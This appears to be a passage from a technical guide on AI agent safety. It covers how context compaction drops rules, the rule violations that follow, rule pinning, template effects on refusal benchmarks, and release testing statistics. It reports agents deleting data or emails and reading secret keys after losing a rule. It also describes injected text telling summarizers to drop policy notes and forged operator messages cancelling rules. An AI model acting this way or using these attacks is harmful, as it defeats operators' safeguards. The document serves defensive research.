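Compaction most increased violations of rules that a model could not have learned in training. Five of Chen's tasks used ordinary company rules, such as writing emails only in English or spending no more than $100. Violations of these rose by 33 to 67 points, with an average of 50. The other four tasks covered actions that safety training often discourages. Violations of these rose by an average of 6 points, with increases of 14 for deleting production data and 10 for reading a secret key, but none for disclosing a social security number or switching off audit logs.

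The increase in violations also depended on where the rule first appeared. In a test with three models and the five company rules, violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user message, 45 in a memory entry and 33 in a tool result. They did not rise when it was in the system message, which the software preserved during compaction.

Chen then had one model write the summary and another continue the task. Each cell shows the share of 15 sessions in which the agent broke the rule.

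| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke few rules with its own summaries but many with DeepSeek's or Claude's, so its good result in the main test came mostly from how it writes summaries. The table supports Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summarizer, but not the further conclusion that they don't depend on the agent. With DeepSeek's summaries, violation rates ranged from 33% to 93% across the agents that read them.

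### Tight summaries and realistic ones

Chen constructed the sessions for the test and set a tight word limit on the summaries. When Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. The 30% in the main result is therefore not an estimate for agents in general use.

Violation rates were still high in small tests with existing software. With the summarizer from LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 sessions and GLM in 70%. With a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages, DeepSeek broke it every time. Repeated compaction also raised the violation rate, which reached 78% after four rounds.

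Wang and colleagues tested longer and more varied conversations. They placed 15 rules, one at a time, in histories of about 100,000 tokens from ordinary chats, tool use and online research. The summarizers kept 17% of the rules on average. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none, because each rule was in the first message. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of conversation.

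The chat histories are somewhat artificial because each joins about 128 separate conversations, and a summarizer might reasonably treat a rule from the first as out of date. But open-weight summarizers also lost most rules in the research histories, which were not joined. The researchers also examined 126 requirements that people had written in real software issues, using the histories of agents that worked on those issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of the requirements.

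Several things helped a rule survive:

- Shorter histories. With 10,000 tokens of tool use, the better summarizers kept about 90% of the rules.
- A later position, closer to the instruction to summarise.
- Clear wording. Calling the rule an important constraint raised its survival from 9.1% to 22.0% with one summarizer, and from 24.4% to 38.3% with another.
- Repetition, although the benefit levelled off after about 30 turns.

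None of these reliably preserves the rules. A summary prompt that specifically asked for rules also helped, but the summaries still kept fewer than 40% of the rules in the chat histories.

### Text aimed at the summarizer

An attacker who controls a web page or document can try to make the summary leave out a rule. Prompt injection usually adds a false instruction, but this form removes a legitimate one. The main table shows no consistent increase in violations over ordinary compaction, but the attacks did affect models that had otherwise done well. GLM's violation rate rose from 0% to 22% under the hidden-instruction attack, and Gemini's rose from 4% to 19% under the bulk-text attack.

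The wording of the instruction matters. Chen tested several versions on three models with the company rules. Claude did not follow the original, but a request for the summarizer to drop policy notes to save space led to violations in 65% of sessions. The same document without any instruction had led to violations in 40%, so part of that effect came from its length. The most effective versions produced violation rates of 85% for GLM and 100% for DeepSeek.

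Giving a summary the system role can create another risk. *Context compression*, a documentation page for LocalAI, a program that runs models locally, describes an optional feature that replaces the oldest turns with a summary in the system role. If the summarizer copies an instruction from a web page, that instruction could reach the model with the system role's authority. No experiment here tested this, but forged system turns show why an operator should check for it.

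### Pinning rules

Pinning excludes a rule from compaction and reinserts it word for word after every summary. In Chen's main test, pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models, with and without the two attacks. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

Pinning the rule did not make agents refuse permitted work. They completed 99% of allowed tasks with the rule pinned and 90% with it in the full history. A prompt that marked outside text as untrusted could not replace pinning, because it could not restore a rule missing from the summary.

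Pinning a rule can fail if recent text appears to come from the operator and cancels it. One such message raised violations from 0% to 17%. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rule only reduced violations to 10%. The false cancellation can work because it reaches the model as text, just as the rule does. Chen concludes that genuine changes to a rule need a trusted channel outside the conversation.

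Someone also has to decide what to pin. Wang and colleagues automated this with a small model that reads each user message and adds any rule it finds to a separate list. The list kept 90–95% of the rules, and adding it to the summary raised correct answers on two-option compliance questions from about 54%, where guessing would give 50%, to 93–96%.

The extractor reads only user messages, so a web page can't add rules to the list. But the extractor also misses genuine rules from memory files or company documents, which the application has to pin separately. The list needs a way to remove rules that the user withdraws, or the agent may keep following them.

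### Long input with nothing removed

Refusal rates can also change when every token is kept. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested agents on harmful and harmless tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of filler text added. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, though the main text describes the final rate as half the original.

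Grok refused less often but did not complete more harmful tasks. Its performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and by 200,000 it could not complete even the harmless tasks. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate, and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed little until it neared its length limit. For the two models tested with both filler positions, performance fell more slowly when the filler came before the task.

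This failure differs from a lost rule because the researchers measured trained refusals and left the whole task in place. Chen's 5,900-token control was too short to reveal such effects. In Wang and colleagues' inbox test, the agent obeyed the rule until compaction at 100,000 tokens, so length alone did not cause the deletions. Hadeliya and colleagues' results cover only four models and the easiest tasks in their benchmark, and the hosting services' filters may have affected the results.

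### Where to put each rule

A rule that should apply in every conversation, such as refusing to help with weapons, belongs in safety training as well as in the prompt. A company's own rules belong in the system prompt, as long as the application sends it with every request and the server never cuts it. The operator has to check both conditions, because programs can differ in whether they keep the system prompt when given the same message list.

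Rules that arise during a conversation need pinning, including spending limits, approval requirements and any restriction the user gives on what the agent may read or change. Pinning the exact words is better than pinning a paraphrase, since a small change can turn "suggest deletions" into "delete".

The server should count tokens after applying the template and before calling the model. If the history is too long, the server can compact it or drop the oldest complete messages. It should return an error if the system prompt, pinned rules, latest message and space for the answer don't all fit in the context window. Cutting the system prompt or pinned rules could remove a safeguard, and cutting the latest message would change what the user asked.

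Actions that are hard to undo need a check outside the model. An email tool can reject recipients outside the company, a payment tool can enforce a spending limit, and a deletion tool can wait until the user presses a button. These checks still work when a summary omits the rule or a false message cancels it. They would also have applied in the 13 inbox sessions where the agent deleted emails just after receiving the rule again.

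Text filters also have length limits, and a safety classifier with a shorter context window than the model's must process long inputs in parts.

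## Testing safety in every format that users can reach

A safety score applies only to the format that the testers used. Whoever signs off a release needs a list of the formats that users, tools and hosting companies can produce, and test results for the same requests in each format. Some of the requests have to be harmless, so a model can't pass by refusing everything. Distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 5% one takes up to about 590 requests per format.

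### A wrong template in a benchmark

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) measures how many of 440 unsafe requests a model fulfils. It includes a small test of evaluation settings, in which the researchers ran five models in their normal templates without a system prompt, then changed one setting at a time. The table shows the share of requests each model fulfilled.

| Model | Normal | Formatting tokens removed | System prompt about safety and helpfulness | System prompt about helpfulness | Prefilled opening |
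|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14% | 44% | 2% | 10% | 62% |
| Llama-2-70B | 12% | 28% | 4% | 7% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | 22% | 9% | 11% | 76% |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | 33% | 19% | 34% | 84% |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | 26% | 11% | 15% | 37% |

(The normal rates look high partly because the benchmark includes topics that many developers allow, such as legal advice.)

Llama-2-7B was the second safest of the five models with the correct template but the least safe without the formatting tokens. Llama-3-8B was the safest without them. A tester whose script left out the template would have ranked these models wrongly.

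The Llama-3-8B result seems to conflict with ChatBug, where the same model answered half or more of the harmful requests when they were sent as bare text. The two studies used different requests and judges, and may also have removed different parts of the template. A prompt that still contained the role words would have resembled the foreign templates in which Llama-3 kept refusing. Published token lists would show what each study removed, which is a good reason to store them with every result.

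### Template defaults in evaluation programs

The widely used program lm-evaluation-harness does not apply a chat template unless the tester asks for one. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Entry Points*, the program prints a warning if the model's name or settings contain "inst" or "chat". The names Qwen3-8B and gemma-7b-it contain neither, so they don't trigger the warning. A task file can also add a prefill through a setting that puts text straight after the assistant marker, according to the program's guide to chat templates.

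AISI's toolkit Inspect has the opposite default. When it runs a model through Hugging Face's software, it applies the tokenizer's template if there is one, according to AISI's *Model Providers*. The tester can switch the template off, but for vLLM this works only if Inspect starts the server itself. If Inspect connects to a server that is already running, the server still applies its own template. A tester who wants to test the model on bare text could then test it with the official template by mistake and get a reassuring result.

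Inspect can pass token IDs to vLLM unchanged, which gives testers exact control over the input. The transcript then shows whatever text the tester attached to those IDs, so the log should include the IDs too.

### The test grid

To list the formats, the team first writes down which parts of the token sequence a caller can change through each interface, then does the same for each tool and hosting company. The table below covers the formats that have caused problems in published tests. "Planted instruction" means a prompt injection in a tool result, and "rule" means a request to break a rule that the operator or user gave earlier.

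| Format | Harmful request | Harmless request | Planted instruction | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official template and system prompt | yes | yes | – | yes |
| No system prompt | yes | yes | – | – |
| No template | yes | yes | – | – |
| Another template | yes | yes | – | – |
| Prefilled answer | yes | yes | – | – |
| Other reasoning setting | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tool definitions and results | yes | yes | yes | yes |
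| Long history, complete | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Long history, compacted or cut | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Misspelled request | yes | yes | – | – |

If the server is supposed to reject a format, the test for that row checks whether it does. The team has to repeat this test for each host.

Four kinds of template or prefill, two system prompt settings, two reasoning settings and three kinds of history make 48 combinations. Testing them all with 600 harmful requests each would take 28,800 answers, compared with 6,000 for the ten rows above. A reasonable approach is to change one setting at a time first, then add the combinations that real clients send, such as a prefill with reasoning off.

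Requests written for a test may also differ from what users send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI takes de-identified conversations with an earlier model, keeps the beginning of each and has the new model write the next reply. These conversations are a good source of long histories for the grid, but they can't cover an interface that is new in the release, since nobody has used it yet.

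### Harmless requests

A model that always refuses would get the best possible score on SORRY-Bench. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models, avoids this problem by reporting safety with and without the template, along with the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model refuses. Its summary score averages safety over three benchmarks, but the individual results matter more for a release because an average can hide one format in which refusals fail.

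The choice of harmless requests affects the result. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two collections, XSTest and OR-Bench, and found that a model can look well balanced on one and refuse far too much on the other. A team can use both, along with ordinary tasks from its own product.

Including harmless requests in a safety test also helps reveal when the test is broken. Meta restricts an API key after repeated policy violations, which a safety test can easily cause. According to AISI's documentation, streamed requests are refused whatever the prompt while the restriction lasts. If the test included only harmful requests, the model would appear perfectly safe.

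### How many requests to send

Suppose that a model fails each request with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test of 300 requests produces no harmful answers, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.99%; with 100 requests, it is 2.95%. Even with 300 requests, the true rate could therefore be about one harmful answer per hundred, and the bound applies only to requests like those in the test.

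Repeating requests adds less information than adding new ones. If N answers come from requests that the model answered m times each, and answers to the same request have a correlation of ρ, the effective number is

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 100 requests, three answers to each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers count as 150, and the bound rises to 2%.

Comparing two formats takes more requests. For failure rates p₁ and p₂ and separate, independent samples, the number per format is

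n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 2% and 5%, this gives 586, or about 590.

A format test should send the same requests in both formats, which changes the analysis. A request with the same outcome in both formats doesn't help to tell them apart. McNemar's test therefore looks only at the requests whose outcome changed, and checks whether the changes go in one direction more often than coin flips would. If ψ is the share of requests whose outcome changes and δ is the difference between the failure rates, the number needed is approximately

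n = [1.96·√ψ + 0.84·√(ψ − δ²)]² ÷ δ²

| Requests that fail in both formats | ψ | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (every failure in the official format recurs) | 3% | 260 |
| 1% | 5% | 434 |
| 0.1% (overlap by chance only) | 6.8% | 591 |

Pairing helps most when the same requests tend to fail in both formats. For example, suppose that 12 of 600 requests fail with the official template, 30 fail without it, and 10 of these fail both times. Then 20 requests fail only without the template and 2 fail only with it. If the template made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 8,000 tests (p = 0.0001). Treating the results as separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.005.

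The grid compares nine formats with the official one. If these tests were independent and no format made a difference, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Dividing the 5% level by nine keeps that chance below 5% but raises the number of separate samples needed from 590 to about 970. It takes fewer samples to keep the 5% level and retest any suspicious format with fresh requests, though a real difference then has to show up twice.

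### How judges err

These calculations assume that the judge labels every answer correctly. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests both with and without the official template, and that the judge catches 93% of them. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of the other answers with the template but 4% without it, the reported rates are 2.8% and 5.8%. Testing more requests would only make this false difference look more certain.

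Such errors are likely because altered formats produce more incoherent text. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the researchers disturbed a Llama model's internal values until it answered a request about a pesticide by repeating the word "the". Llama Guard made the same mistake as phrase matching and counted this as a successful attack. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, which is instructed to exclude irrelevant output, did not. Llama Guard was also the stricter of ChatBug's two judges, so even the lower rates for bare text may include some nonsense.

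Off-topic answers are harder to classify than refusals. *SpeechJBB* (2026), a test of models that accept speech, compared a model judge with two human annotators. In 23 of the 120 comparisons where the judge chose "jailbroken", the annotator considered the answer off-topic. The judge and the annotator disagreed about whether an answer was a refusal or harmful in only 2 of 360 comparisons.

Phrase matching can also miss harmful answers. The phrase list in *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) includes "never", "is not" and "harmful", which could easily appear in a harmful answer.

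Answers cut off by the length limit need their own label. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) describes a model that refused 5 of 100 harmless requests and reached the limit on another 21. Counting those unfinished answers as refusals would have given a false refusal rate of 26%.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used one judge model with 12 different judge prompts to score the same systems. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and rewording the prompt without changing its structure moved the rate by up to 20 percentage points. The judge's prompt therefore has to stay fixed across formats and releases.

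A practical set of labels is refusal, harmful answer, safe answer without a refusal, off-topic, incoherent and cut off. The judge in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also has a label for gibberish that contains harmful material, which is worth copying because an incoherent answer can still include a usable instruction. People should then label a random sample of answers from each format.

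### The model tested and the model served

Even a complete grid describes only the system that the testers reached. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the ICML conference in 2026, examined whether outsiders can connect a published safety evaluation to the system that customers use. The researchers reviewed public documentation from 13 providers, of which seven develop models and six host them. Their chain-of-custody criterion has three parts:

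- a version identifier for the model that the provider evaluated
- an identifier, visible through the API, for the version it is serving
- a clear account of which changes in behavior lead to a new evaluation or limit earlier safety claims

No provider met the full criterion. This result concerns public documents, so a provider may keep better records internally.

The researchers also ran four small probes of deployed systems and found that behavior can vary with the type of response, the serving context, the language and time. They examined safe responses that redirect the user without refusing, compared endpoints that serve DeepSeek V3, compared languages within a single deployment, and repeated requests with deterministic settings over 30 days.

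The probes can't show why two endpoints differ. The difference could come from the weights, a filter, a system prompt or the chat template, and nothing public ties either endpoint to a particular tested model. None of the probes was designed to vary the template, so the audit doesn't measure format mismatch. It does suggest additions to the grid, including every language the product supports, and it supports having a separate label for safe answers that aren't refusals, since a judge that looks only for refusals would count a redirection as a failure.

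In *Silent Updates*, a separate audit of nine developers and seven hosts, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that only Anthropic named a fixed, callable version of the model it had evaluated, and that no developer let outsiders verify that the served system matched the evaluated one. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Better identification is possible, because the hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available.

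Tests have found that the same model can produce different outputs on different hosts. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites a mid-2024 audit in which 11 of 31 endpoints for Llama models produced different output distributions from Meta's weights. *DiFR* (2025) found large differences between hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, and lists different tokenizers or chat templates among the possible causes. A company that releases a model through several hosts should therefore run at least a short version of the grid on each.

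### Release rules

The team should set its release rules before it sees the test results. Nobody has established a generally correct limit on harmful answers, so the company has to set one for each kind of harm. For help with weapons, one confirmed harmful answer may be enough to stop a release.

| Finding in a format that users can reach | Decision |
|---|---|
| Results missing, or the test used the wrong tokens | No release until the test is complete |
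| Upper bound on harmful answers exceeds the company's limit | Block |
| Clearly more harmful answers than in the official format, confirmed by reading them | Block, or close the format and test that it is closed |
| Many more refusals or incoherent answers to harmless requests | Block if the product depends on the format, otherwise review |
| Judges disagree about the outcome | Human review |
| Tokens differ from training, but results are the same | Find the cause before release |

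The limit on the upper bound and the comparison with the official format are both necessary. In a small test, the comparison can miss a serious difference, and it shows no difference if a model is equally unsafe in every format.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a release procedure for systems that answer from retrieved documents, also includes the first rule. Under this procedure, missing evidence can lead to "not evaluable" or manual review, but never to approval.

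*SURE*, by Han, Jung and Lee, tests a gate for model updates that applies an exact paired test to a fixed set of safety requests and returns release, block or escalate. Across 10 pairs of models and 12 judges, the paired test rejected in 56 of 120 cases. No pair of models had rejections under more than 11 of the 12 judges, so the judges must have disagreed on at least six pairs. Other paired tests agreed with this one in 95 of 96 comparisons. The choice of paired test hardly matters, so a team should spend its effort on validating the judge.

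### When to run the grid again

The tests need to be rerun after any change to the weights, template, tokenizer, system prompt, serving software, filters or compaction settings. Abraham and Bucknall propose a full evaluation when refusals on a fixed set of requests change significantly, and a public log entry when a component such as the tokenizer or system prompt changes. A team that controls its own server can easily run a few hundred requests after each component change.

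Template errors can be caught even earlier, without loading any model weights. toolcall-lint's *Tool-calling compatibility*, a personal project, checks how templates render tool calls. In August 2026, it loaded templates from 18 of 20 repositories and found nine failures of required behavior.

Hosted models also need to be retested on a schedule, because they can change without notice. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked refusals by OpenAI and DeepSeek models on more than 400 social issues and could detect policy changes that the companies had not announced. A provider can also assign an existing name to a different model. Since September 10, 2026, DeepSeek has answered requests for deepseek-v4-flash with V4.1 Flash, so a rerun under the old name tests the newer model.

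### Logs and tracing a failure

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) divides an evaluation into identity (which model, prompt and data), execution, scoring and the final claim, and recommends keeping evidence for each. Dividing execution further helps with format problems.

| Layer | What to log | Test after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Answer, stop reason, judge version and prompt | Read the answer and use a second judge |
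| Template and tokenizer | Template hash, tokenizer version, token numbers | Compare the tokens with those from training |
| Length handling | Token counts before and after, what the server cut, any summary | Repeat with the full history |
| Batching | Batch size, padding, attention mask | Run the prompt alone |
| Routing and filters | Host, returned model name, filter version | Send the same messages by another route |
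| Weights | Checkpoint hash, numerical precision | Send the same tokens to a reference copy |

Token numbers can be decoded into the user's words, so these logs need the same protection as the conversations. Even if the server logs only a sample of requests, it should record every truncation.

To trace a failure, the engineer first checks the answer itself, because a judge's mistake is the quickest fault to rule out. If the answer is harmful, the engineer sends the logged token IDs to a reference copy of the model, several times if sampling is random. If the reference copy refuses, the cause is probably in batching, routing, filters or the served weights. If it also complies, the engineer renders the original messages with the training code and tries again. If the model now refuses, the cause is probably in the template, the tokenizer or truncation. If it still complies, its training did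 not cover the request well enough.

A deployment with a matching weight hash can still have a safety fault in its routing layer. *The name is not the model* describes a single model name that led to two serving routes with different safety outcomes. A component in the route caused the difference, so checking the weights would not have revealed it. The test covered one name and 100 samples, so it shows that the fault can happen but not how often.

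Once the team has a fix, it should rerun the failed row and the official format, then add the conversation to the permanent test set. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires at least one such change to the evaluation after every failure. If the possible harm is serious, someone outside the team has to verify the fix.
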